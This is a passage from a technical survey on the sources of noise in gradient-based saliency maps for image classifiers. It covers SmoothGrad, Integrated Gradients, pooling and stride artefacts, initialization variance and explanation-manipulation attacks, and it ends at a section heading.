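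Researchers still use shattering to justify smoothing. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) describes a method for changing a classifier's answer by editing the image in a way people can understand. The method trains a smoother stand-in for the classifier, partly on blends of pairs of images and their labels, so that following the gradient produces meaningful edits instead of adversarial artefacts. This could work for reasons unrelated to ripples, because training on blended images may also change which features the stand-in learns.

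### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A derivative at one point can also mislead by being too small. Suppose a score S increases with the amount x of some feature until x = 1 and then stays flat, so S(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0. Because the feature has saturated the score, a saliency map would show it as black.

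Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 to deal with this problem. The method starts from a baseline x̄, often a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image. It then multiplies each averaged derivative by the change in that input:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇S(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In the example with x = 2 and x̄ = 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the feature added to the score. In general, the values for all inputs add up to S(x) − S(x̄). In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used 30 points and checked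 that the values approximately added up.

Saturation explains why the object might be too dark, but it doesn't by itself explain the speckled background. It can make the speckle more visible, though. If the derivatives on the object are close to zero, even weak fluctuations elsewhere will look bright once the display stretches the brightness range.

Integrated Gradients also averages out ripples along its path. From 0 to 1, the average slope of the rippled function above is within 1% of the true trend. If ripples were the main cause of saliency noise, one might expect the method to produce clean maps. But when Smilkov and colleagues looked through a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps less coherent than those from their own method. The comparison isn't decisive, because Integrated Gradients averages along one line through darkened versions of the image and multiplies by pixel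 differences, which can add edges from the photograph.

### SmoothGrad

The method Smilkov and colleagues proposed, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over random images close to the original:

M(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇S(x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is a fresh pattern of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, though the ideal level varied between images. More samples made the maps smoother, but they saw little change beyond about 50.

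Smilkov and colleagues judged the results entirely by eye, because there is no correct saliency map to compare against. They looked at whether the bright pixels fell on the object and whether, in an image with two objects, the maps for the two classes highlighted different objects. SmoothGrad did well on both, and helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. They called their explanation a conjecture and noted that SmoothGrad might work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

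SmoothGrad's recommended settings give some reason to doubt this view. The plot showed the gradient fluctuating along a path made with noise of 0.01, and noise of that strength should be enough to average out such fast fluctuations. If pixel values span a range of 1, the recommended noise is 10 to 20 times as strong and makes the image visibly grainy. The stronger noise gives better maps, which suggests that SmoothGrad also removes variation in the gradient across image changes large enough for people to see.

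### The gradient of a smoothed score

The average in SmoothGrad is itself a gradient. Define a smoothed score as the average score over noisy copies of the image,

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)],

where E denotes the average over the noise. Since the noise doesn't depend on x, one can differentiate inside the average:

∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as n grows, so a SmoothGrad map is, up to sampling error, an ordinary saliency map of a different function.

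For Gaussian noise, the exact average also equals E[ε S(x + ε)]/σ², so one can estimate it from the scores of noisy images without computing derivatives. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves the closely related result that SmoothGrad gives the same expected map as C-LIME, which fits a linear function to the scores of noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore measures the effect of finite rather than infinitesimal changes. The same paper shows that the average is stable. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, the exact SmoothGrad maps of two images differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the images.

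Averaging over Gaussian noise is also the basis of randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples. As *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) explains, the smoothed classifier gives the answer that the original classifier would give most often across noisy copies of the image. This comes with a guarantee. Let p_A and p_B be the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. No perturbation with Euclidean length below

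(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) derives from a bound that depends only on the noise level and not on the original network. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.32. *GSmooth* (2022), which extends the defence to other kinds of image change, also begins its proof by moving the derivative inside the average.

Randomized smoothing and SmoothGrad use the same mathematical operation for different purposes. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier, usually by averaging its decisions or probabilities. SmoothGrad averages the class score only to draw a saliency map, so the classifier and its adversarial examples stay the same. Whether classifiers that use randomized smoothing have clearer gradients is a separate, empirical question.

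### Later refinements

SmoothGrad maps still contain some speckle. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example map that had largely stopped changing after 50 to 70 samples but still had noise at 100. Noise from too few samples should keep shrinking as one adds more, so speckle that persists is part of the gradient of the smoothed score itself.

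Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining noise to samples that are not valid images. Adding Gaussian noise to a very dark or very bright pixel often pushes its value outside the permitted range. With the noise level at 20%, this happened to 12.62% of pixel values in a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, σ, based on its distance from the nearer end of the range. At the recommended setting, σ is that distance divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of 0.22, a dark pixel of value 0.05 gets 0.022, and a black pixel gets none.

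They report that AdaptGrad removes almost all the noise. However, the 12.62% counts invalid samples and doesn't measure how much speckle those samples cause. Two of their four numerical tests measure how sparse or simple a map is, and a method could do well on these by hiding things the network responds to.

FusionGrad averages over noise in the network's weights as well as in the image. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids repeated sampling by replacing the network's hard on-off switches with softer ones when computing the explanation.

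The noise level σ remains difficult to choose. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes its effect in terms of how quickly the score varies as the image changes. Taking a derivative amplifies fast variation, and averaging over noise suppresses it. Together they multiply the height of a wave of frequency ω by ω exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/σ. The choice of σ therefore determines which scale of variation the map emphasises. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) lists this dependence on σ among the main criticisms of SmoothGrad, because the maps can change drastically with the setting.

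The problem is worse for a variant called SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the derivatives before averaging them. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that a pixel can look unimportant in this variant at one value of σ and important at another. In the ripple example, squaring stops the positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so with σ = 0.01 the average is about 51, with 1 coming from the trend and 50 from the ripple. With almost no noise, the result can be anywhere from 0 to 121, depending on t.

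### Changing the map without changing the answer

If tiny changes to an image alter its gradient, someone could choose them deliberately. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small perturbations that change a saliency map as much as possible without changing the network's prediction. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. Their method resembles an ordinary iterative attack, but it follows the gradient of a measure of how much the map changes. This requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search and tested the resulting images on the original network. In one case, they moved the bright area of the map from a truck to a cloud above it.

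Their control experiment is more relevant to ordinary saliency noise. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel in the image by 8 brightness levels, without trying to affect the map. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 brightest pixels in the original map were still among the 1,000 brightest afterwards, but the overall shape of the map did not change much. This is what one would expect if a map consisted of a fairly stable coarse part plus fine detail that fluctuates.

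Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a model that applies a nonlinear function to a single weighted sum, the same perturbation is best for attacking both the map and the prediction. In a deeper network, the two directions tended to be nearly perpendicular across 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. This suggests that an unstable map and an unstable prediction are largely separate weaknesses. The evidence is weakened by the size of the input space, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in that many dimensions.

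Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map match a target of their choice. Starting from an image x, they looked for a nearby image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation map, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two aims. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, or a map that spelled out a sentence, with changes that were hardly visible. The attack worked on six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients. In their main experiments on VGG-16, the classifications stayed the same and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

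Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the gradient's rapid change to curvature. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. The rippled function behaves similarly in one dimension. When t goes from 0 to 0.00314, the slope changes from 11 to −9, but f changes by only 0.003.

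Their remedy is to compute the map with a smoother copy of the network, in which

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz})

replaces each ReLU. A large β stays close to the original ReLU, while a smaller β rounds off the corner and lowers the bound on the curvature. They found that β around 1 works well. For a network with a single ReLU, they prove that this is equivalent to averaging the gradient over noise that is close to Gaussian, much as SmoothGrad does. In deeper networks the two methods gave visually similar maps. Either kind of smoothing largely recovered the original map from a manipulated image, and both were harder to manipulate even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly.

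These experiments are good evidence that gradients of trained networks can change sharply over tiny distances. They are weaker evidence of how much speckle in an ordinary map comes from such changes, because the targeted attacks look for the worst nearby image. Curvature makes manipulation possible, but so does retraining the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model can be retrained to produce a different map for the same image.

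### An average over a neighbourhood

A saliency map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at one image, and after a perturbation it correctly gives the sensitivity at another. If the maps differ, the network responds differently at the two points. Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude from such differences that saliency maps are wrong. On this reading, the noise is a true property of the network, and averaging measures sensitivity over many images instead of at one. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly groups adding input noise with other methods that explain a smoother substitute for the network.

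One reply is that a derivative at a single point doesn't describe any change a person could make to the image either. Brightness in an 8-bit image changes in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. The rippled function has a slope of 11 at t = 0, but raising t by one such step lowers f by about 0.003, so the derivative has the wrong sign for the smallest change the image file can store. Studying real changes requires looking at a neighbourhood of some size, and the difficulty is choosing one that fits the question.

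SmoothGrad usually averages gradients over a much larger neighbourhood than the one that matters for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet by changing each input by about one 8-bit brightness step, whereas SmoothGrad with 10% noise typically changes each input by about 25 steps. Some of the sensitivity it averages away may be meaningless fluctuation, but some may extend far enough for an attacker to use, so critics say smoothing can hide real sensitivity.

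## The view that pooling and striding put the pattern there

Another explanation is that saliency noise comes from the way convolutional networks resize their data. They shrink an image in several steps before computing a score, and the backward pass enlarges the gradient back to the image's size. Strided convolutions and pooling layers treat neighbouring pixels unequally, so the enlarged gradient contains fine detail that is not in the image. If this is the main cause, most of the noise would appear regardless of what the network had learned.

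### How the backward pass leaves a grid

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Smooth Deep Saliency*. A convolution with stride 2 is applied to a blank image of 16 by 16 pixels, all with the value 1. Its 2×2 kernel has weights 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. Because the kernel moves two pixels at a time, it covers the image in 64 separate blocks. Each block gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the outputs add up to 128.

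The derivative of this sum with respect to a pixel is the weight that multiplied the pixel. In every block, it is 1 for three pixels and −1 for the one at the bottom right, so the derivatives form a regular grid even on a blank image. With stride 1, every pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by all four weights, and its derivative would be their sum, 2.

The grid is nevertheless a correct derivative, and an attacker could use it. Raising every pixel by ε raises the sum by 128ε, but raising three pixels in each block by ε and lowering the fourth by ε raises it by 256ε. A saliency map that shows absolute values would hide this grid, because every derivative has an absolute value of 1. It would show a grid if the four weights differed in absolute value.

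A 1×1 kernel with stride 2 is the extreme case. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that such a kernel uses only one position in four, so the other three receive no gradient from it. ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers.

Max-pooling has a similar effect for a different reason. Suppose a gradient g arrives at a 2×2 block. Max-pooling sends all of it to the largest value, while average-pooling gives each of the four g/4. If the largest value comes first, one can write the max-pooling gradient as

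(g, 0, 0, 0) = (g/4, g/4, g/4, g/4) + (3g/4, −g/4, −g/4, −g/4).

The first term is what average pooling would have passed on. The second contains only variation within the block and accounts for three quarters of the total squared length.

The largest value can be anywhere in its block, so max-pooling leaves an irregular pattern rather than a grid. The pattern can also move. If the two largest values in a block are 0.50 and 0.49, a change of just over 0.01 can shift the block's whole gradient to a different position. SmoothGrad's averaging should therefore blur this pattern. It can't remove a grid left by strides this way, because that grid falls on the same pixels in every noisy copy.

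### Uneven overlap

This analysis goes back to *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), which mainly explains a flaw in computer-generated images. Many image generators enlarge a small array by deconvolution, in which each value contributes to a square of the larger array. If the width of the square is not divisible by the spacing between squares, the squares overlap unevenly. With a width of 3 and a spacing of 2, some positions receive one contribution and others four. The generators produced checkerboards even before training, and the checkerboards disappeared when Odena and colleagues resized the array and then applied an ordinary convolution.

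The backward pass through a convolution is a deconvolution, so gradients can have the same flaw. If all the weights were equal, some pixels would have derivatives four times as large as their neighbours'. With random weights that average zero, the contributions partly cancel and the typical ratio falls to two. Wider kernels reduce the difference further. A 7×7 kernel with stride 2, for example, gives some pixels 16 contributions and others 9.

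Odena and colleagues saw the consequences when they trained image generators against a discriminator, a second network whose gradient is used to improve the generator. If the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, the generated images could acquire a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. The pattern was very mild when the first layer was an ordinary convolution. They also saw some less regular noise in feature visualizations, which they attributed to max-pooling. Olah's later article in *Distill* offered the same explanation for visualization noise.

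They also suggested a link with adversarial examples, because small changes to a few pixels might have outsized effects if the derivative is concentrated on them. They said they had not investigated this. As with the few very large derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues noticed, the effect depends on which norm limits the attacker's changes. In the pooling example, concentrating the gradient on one position doubles its Euclidean length, from g/2 to g, but leaves the sum of absolute values at g. Concentration alone would therefore help an ℓ2 attack but not an ℓ∞ attack.

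### Pooling in trained and untrained networks

Muzellec and colleagues measured the effect in a ResNet50. They followed the gradient backward through the network and computed at each layer the same frequency slope they used for saliency maps. A slope near zero means a lot of fine detail.

The slope jumped toward zero at each downsampling step and stayed fairly stable between steps. The jumps alone prove little, because the size of the gradient array changes there too. Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes from arrays of different sizes are not comparable. Comparing different networks at the same layer is more informative. An untrained ResNet50 had nearly the same profile as the trained one, which suggests the architecture produces the pattern. A version with average-pooling had clearly less fine detail.

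In the average-pooling ResNet50 they had replaced the strided convolutions as well as the max-pooling, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two matters more. VGG16 is a cleaner case because max-pooling does all its downsampling. In VGG16, the convolutions made the gradient smoother as it passed backward through the network, and each max-pooling layer made it rougher again. When average-pooling replaced max-pooling, it reduced the fine detail below the level the convolutions left. The untrained VGG16 had slightly more fine detail than the trained one. Max-pooling with stride 1 added less fine detail than with stride 2, but going from stride 2 to stride 4 made no significant difference.

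Muzellec and colleagues did not test these substitutions on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, or on a vision transformer. Filtering out the high frequencies helped less on the transformer, and they acknowledge that a different mechanism may operate there.

### Filtering the gradient

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cutoff from the gradient before drawing the map. They chose the cutoff separately for each network and explanation method to maximise faithfulness, which is the score on an insertion test minus the score on a deletion test. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with the most important on the map, and tracks the class probability, which should fall quickly. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. They selected cutoffs on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,280 others.

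| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

Most scores rose, though a few fell. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and uses no gradient, still had the best score on ResNet50, at 0.41. But it took 626 seconds for 100 images, while filtered SmoothGrad took 48.

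Some gain in faithfulness is unsurprising, since the cutoffs were chosen to maximise it. The maps also became more stable in most cases, though the cutoffs were not chosen for stability. For the plain gradient on ResNet50, the sensitivity score fell from 0.67 to 0.53. Muzellec and colleagues also checked that smoothness alone does not raise the faithfulness score. Random smooth blobs scored −0.018 and random scattered pixels 0.041.

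The improvement is weaker evidence about pooling than it may seem. In one ResNet50 example, the best cutoff was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unchanged. A stride-2 layer at the input leaves a grid that repeats every 2 pixels, and deeper ones can leave grids that repeat every 4 or 8. A cutoff of 10 removes those grids, but it also removes almost all other fine detail, whatever its cause. SmoothGrad also improved on the vision transformer, which has no max-pooling.

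Herdt and colleagues, in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, removed the grid more selectively. They computed maps for hidden layers and did not change the first downsampling step, so their results don't apply directly to maps of pixels. One fix averages each strided layer's gradient over four copies shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. On ResNet50, it reduced the total variation of gradient maps by 13.2%. Another fix replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth resizing step between them, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. It reduced total variation by 8.2% and lowered accuracy from 76.15% to 76.05%. Most of the variation between neighbouring positions remained after either fix.

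A third fix averaged the network's forward pass over the four shifts. ResNet50's accuracy dropped to 73.00%, and ResNet34's dropped from 73.29% to 53.25%. The trained ResNet34 apparently depended a good deal on the exact positions its strided layers sampled, although blurring from the averaging may account for some of the loss.

The deletion test supports the same conclusion. With DeepLIFT, another explanation method, the resized networks had a deletion score 11.8% higher (worse) than the originals. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks rely on fewer pixels because striding makes some pixels count more than others. If so, the uneven map accurately reflected how the network uses its input.

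### What the prediction test can show

Muzellec and colleagues regard the high frequencies as noise partly because the gradient still predicts the network's output without them. They perturbed the image and compared the real output with the gradient's linear prediction, filtering the gradient more heavily each time. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, but was much larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled version of it. On ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the errors with zeros and with shuffled gradients were about ten times that of the most heavily filtered gradient.

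The relevance of this to adversarial examples depends on the direction of the perturbation. Muzellec and colleagues varied its size but do not say how they chose its direction, and they describe no attack. The choice matters because filtering changes the predicted effect of a perturbation δ by δ·g_H, where g_H is the fine part of the gradient that the filter removes:

- If δ is smooth enough to pass through the filter unchanged, δ·g_H is exactly zero, however large g_H may be.
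- If δ is random, δ·g_H is typically only about 1/388 of its largest possible value for a 224×224 colour image, so it may be negligible beside the error that comes from the network's nonlinearity.
- If an attacker points δ along g_H, the contributions add up to ‖δ‖₂‖g_H‖₂, the largest possible value.

Success with smooth or random perturbations would be a reason to leave the fine detail out of an explanation of ordinary changes to an image, but it wouldn't show that the detail is useless to an attacker.

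### The frequencies that attacks use

If the pooling pattern is what makes networks easy to attack, adversarial perturbations should contain a lot of fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that perturbations of ordinarily trained networks do contain more fine detail, and that adversarial training shifts perturbations toward low frequencies. They also tested sensitivity without an attack by adding a single wave of fixed strength to each image and recording the error rate for every frequency. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinarily trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

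These results are compatible with the pooling view, but Yin and colleagues offer another explanation. They trained and tested networks on only the high frequencies of ImageNet photographs. The networks reached 50% accuracy, although people could barely see what remained in the images. Fine detail helps to identify objects, so a network may become sensitive to it because training rewards accuracy. Architecture alone also can't easily explain the effect of adversarial training, which changes the weights but not the strides or pooling layers.

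A later paper, *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), argues that the spectrum of adversarial examples depends on the dataset and is neither high- nor low-frequency. According to the paper, people assumed that attacks were essentially high-frequency because the perturbations are invisible and because blurring or JPEG compression at first seemed to stop them. The paper also criticises the blurring experiments because the opposite test is not possible, since removing the low frequencies would also remove most of what defines the class.

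*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a perturbation's spectrum also depends on the network. Perturbations for a network biased toward low frequencies had more of their strength at those frequencies. For ordinarily trained networks, both the low- and high-frequency parts of a perturbation remained effective.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) compared two attacks on four networks and three datasets using wavelets, which split an image into a coarse version and fine detail and can then split the coarse version again. The perturbations appeared mainly in the finer parts of the coarse version, between the coarsest content and the finest detail. A grid that repeats every two pixels would belong to the finest detail, so it doesn't match this result well, though the wider grids from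 deeper layers might. The wavelets did not completely separate the perturbations from the image.

Patterns that suit one network's downsampling may carry over to other networks that downsample in the same way. In 2023 work on inverting networks, Herdt and colleagues used unconstrained gradient descent to find images that gave an early stage of ResNet50 the same activations as a photograph. These images also matched the photographs better than images from a trained generator did when compared using the activations of ResNet34, which has strided convolutions too (similarity of 0.974 against 0.954). They matched worse than the generator's images when compared using VGG19, which uses max-pooling (0.722 against 0.801). Adversarial examples often transfer between networks as well, and shared strides could contribute to that. But VGG19 differs from the ResNets in more than its downsampling, and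 the images in this study were not adversarial examples.

### Changing the downsampling

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the downsampling method affects robustness. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three methods (average-pooling, max-pooling and strides), with three downsampling steps per network. Accuracy was almost the same across methods, but the average-pooling networks were harder to attack.

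Their theory predicted this advantage from the size of the gradient. Before training, an ordinary layer with n inputs per unit has random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps signal strength steady from layer to layer. Average-pooling has fixed weights of 1/n, so each 2×2 average-pooling step should halve the gradient's length, and three steps should make it eight times smaller. The trained networks gained less than that because their gradients were about ten times larger than predicted, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could not say why.

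So the choice of downsampling affects robustness, at least in small networks, but the grid may not be the cause. Average-pooling makes the gradient smaller as well as smoother, and the first-order formulas depend only on size. Separating the two effects would require comparing networks whose gradients are equally large but differ in fine detail. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that filtering gradients during training might improve robustness, but they did not try it.

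### What an untrained network can show

The untrained ResNet50 shows that an architecture with random weights is enough to produce fine detail in the gradient, but not that training leaves this detail unchanged. The slope measures only how much detail there is at each scale, so two maps can have the same slope and bright pixels in different places. Training could therefore change which pixels matter while leaving the overall texture much the same.

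Vulnerability before training doesn't require a downsampling grid either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, with standard random weights, the first-order effect of an attack grows with the square root of the number of input values. This holds for convolutional networks with or without strides, and for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before. A fully connected network has no downsampling grid, and its gradient before training is random speckle, but in theory it is about as vulnerable as a strided network with the same number of inputs. In their tests on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side, the growth persisted in convolutional networks after training.

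An untrained network's answers are also arbitrary, so an attack on it replaces one meaningless answer with another. Learned vulnerability means that tiny changes to the input can make a network's correct answers wrong, and it depends on how training changed the weights.

The grid that strides leave in a network's gradients can remain even after adversarial training has made the network more robust. Herdt and colleagues applied the fixes from *Smooth Deep Saliency* to an adversarially trained ResNet50 and reduced the total variation of its hidden-layer gradient maps by 14.1% to 20.7%, depending on the fix, compared with 8.2% to 16.3% for the ordinary ResNet50.

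## The view that training leaves the noisy directions undetermined

Training changes a network only through its outputs on the training images. These images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, so many different networks can do equally well on them and still respond differently to patterns that natural images rarely contain. Saliency noise may show the network's response to such patterns. Training barely constrains that response, so it depends on the initial weights and on chance. An attacker can still exploit it, because an attack doesn't have to resemble a natural change to the image.

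### Leftover weights in a linear classifier

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier. Its score is S(x) = w·x, and the loss depends on the weights only through the products w·xᵢ with the training images. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is therefore a weighted sum of training images, and so is every training step. Split the weights into two parts,

w = w_data + w_rest,

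where w_data is a weighted sum of training images and w_rest is perpendicular to all of them. Gradient descent changes only w_data, so after training w_rest is exactly what it was at initialization.

These leftover weights have no effect on the scores of the training images, since w_rest·xᵢ = 0. But the saliency map of a linear classifier is w itself, so random initial weights leave random speckle in the map. Suppose the images have 150,528 input values, the initial weights have a typical size of 1/√150,528, and the training images span only a small fraction of the dimensions. The absolute values in w_rest then add up to about 310. If an attacker can change each input value by up to ε = 0.007, the limit Goodfellow and colleagues used against GoogLeNet, they could raise the score of a class by about 2.2 through these weights alone. That multiplies the odds of the class relative to a rival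 whose score stays the same by about nine.

Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, removes w_rest because nothing builds it up again. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the weights of a linear model trained this way end up as a weighted sum of training images. Removing w_rest can take a long time; with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, 37% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

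Deep networks don't preserve their initial weights so exactly. A first-layer filter of 7 by 7 pixels with three color channels has only 147 weights, and patches of photographs vary at least a little in all 147 dimensions. Training can therefore change the filter in any direction, though it does so slowly in directions where photographs vary little. Changes in later layers also alter the network's response to unnatural patterns as a side effect. This response therefore probably changes during training but remains arbitrary.

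### Thirty networks, thirty maps

If chance settles much of the gradient, networks that differ only by chance should have different saliency maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, each from a different random initialization. All of them classified between 87.4% and 89.1% of the validation images correctly. For each image, they computed the score gradient of every network and then took the mean μ and the standard deviation σ across networks at every input value. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of the two:

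SNR = ‖μ‖₂ / ‖σ‖₂.

The ratio averaged 0.59, so the part that varied between networks was about 1.7 times as long as the part they shared. Across three architectures and two datasets, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. In the most extreme examples, which Woerl and colleagues picked by hand, the area that one network's map highlighted barely overlapped with the average map.

The ratio r determines the expected overlap between two networks' gradients. If each gradient is μ plus an independent deviation, the cosine of the angle between two of them is about r²/(1 + r²), which is 0.26 for r = 0.59 and 0.16 for r = 0.44. The gradients are related but far from identical. Thirty unrelated gradients would still give an r of about 1/√30, or 0.18, because they would not cancel completely when averaged.

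Most of the disagreement comes from random choices during training, such as which images go into each batch, rather than from the initial weights. When Woerl and colleagues started every network from the same weights, so that only these choices could make them differ, the ratio rose from 0.694 to only 0.830. By a rough calculation from these values, initialization accounts for 12% to 30% of the variance, depending on how much of its effect the new average includes.

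To study the effect of architecture, they trained groups of 20 small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Widening the layers raised the ratio roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, as one would expect if many parallel paths average out. Adding layers, ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it. The simplest linear networks agreed best by a wide margin. Their training problem is convex, so different runs cannot end up in separate local minima.

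Smoothing each map did not bring the networks into agreement. These are the average ratios on Imagenette for several methods, some of them measured on a sample of the images:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP (estimates contributions by comparing many partly hidden inputs) | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
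| Grad-CAM (uses the gradient at the last convolutional stage) | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients gave no improvement on this dataset and only a modest one on CIFAR-10. The networks apparently also differ in how they respond over a whole neighbourhood of the image, since averaging over nearby images should have helped much more if rapid fluctuations in each gradient were the main cause of their disagreement.

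Averaging over networks works better. The part that varies between networks shrinks by a factor of the square root of their number, so averaging 30 networks improves the ratio about 5.5-fold, and the averaged maps look cleaner. Woerl and colleagues also used the averaged gradients of 20 networks to make feature visualizations, which were often cleaner than those from a single network and seemed to show more complete features of the class.

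However, each map is the exact gradient of its own network, so the maps can disagree without any of them being wrong. Someone attacking one network needs that network's gradient, not the average. Woerl and colleagues call the variation noise because they want to learn about the data, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. The average map is the gradient of the networks' average score, so it correctly describes a different classifier. At a ratio of 0.59, that gradient is about half as long as a typical single network's. An ℓ2 attack of a given size should therefore move the average score about half as far as it would move a typical single network's score, though Woerl and colleagues ran no attacks.

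The variation could also be meaningful. If a class has many useful features and each network learns only some of them, the maps will differ even though each shows something real. Woerl and colleagues thought the variation they saw came partly from such differences in focus and partly from background noise.

### A change to the scores that the loss cannot detect

Part of the score gradient has no effect on a network's answers at all, even on images unlike any in the training data. As noted earlier, Srinivas and Fleuret showed this by adding the same function to every class score. If that function is h(x), the extra factor e^h cancels in the softmax:

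exp(S_c + h) / Σ_j exp(S_j + h) = e^h exp(S_c) / (e^h Σ_j exp(S_j)) = p_c.

Each score gradient, however, becomes ∇S_c + ∇h. To make the map for class c at an image x₀ show any chosen pattern T, it is enough to set

h(x) = (T − ∇S_c(x₀))·x.

The gradient of the new score at x₀ then equals T. Attacks on the loss don't change, because ∇h cancels in the differences ∇S_j − ∇S_c that make up the loss gradient.

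*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM on a VGG19 network pretrained on ImageNet. After such an alteration, the heatmap computed from the pre-softmax scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image instead of the soccer ball. The heatmap computed from the probabilities did not change.

Ordinary training probably leaves little noise of this kind. The last layer usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features, and the cross-entropy updates to the weights of the different classes add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the average of these weights over all classes therefore stays at its initial value, which is small. With 1,000 classes and independent random initial weights, the average weight vector is only about 1/32 as long as the initial weight vector of a single class.

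Training doesn't completely determine the loss gradient either. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a tiny ripple to the loss, like the one in the earlier example, can change its gradient enormously.

### The density model inside a classifier

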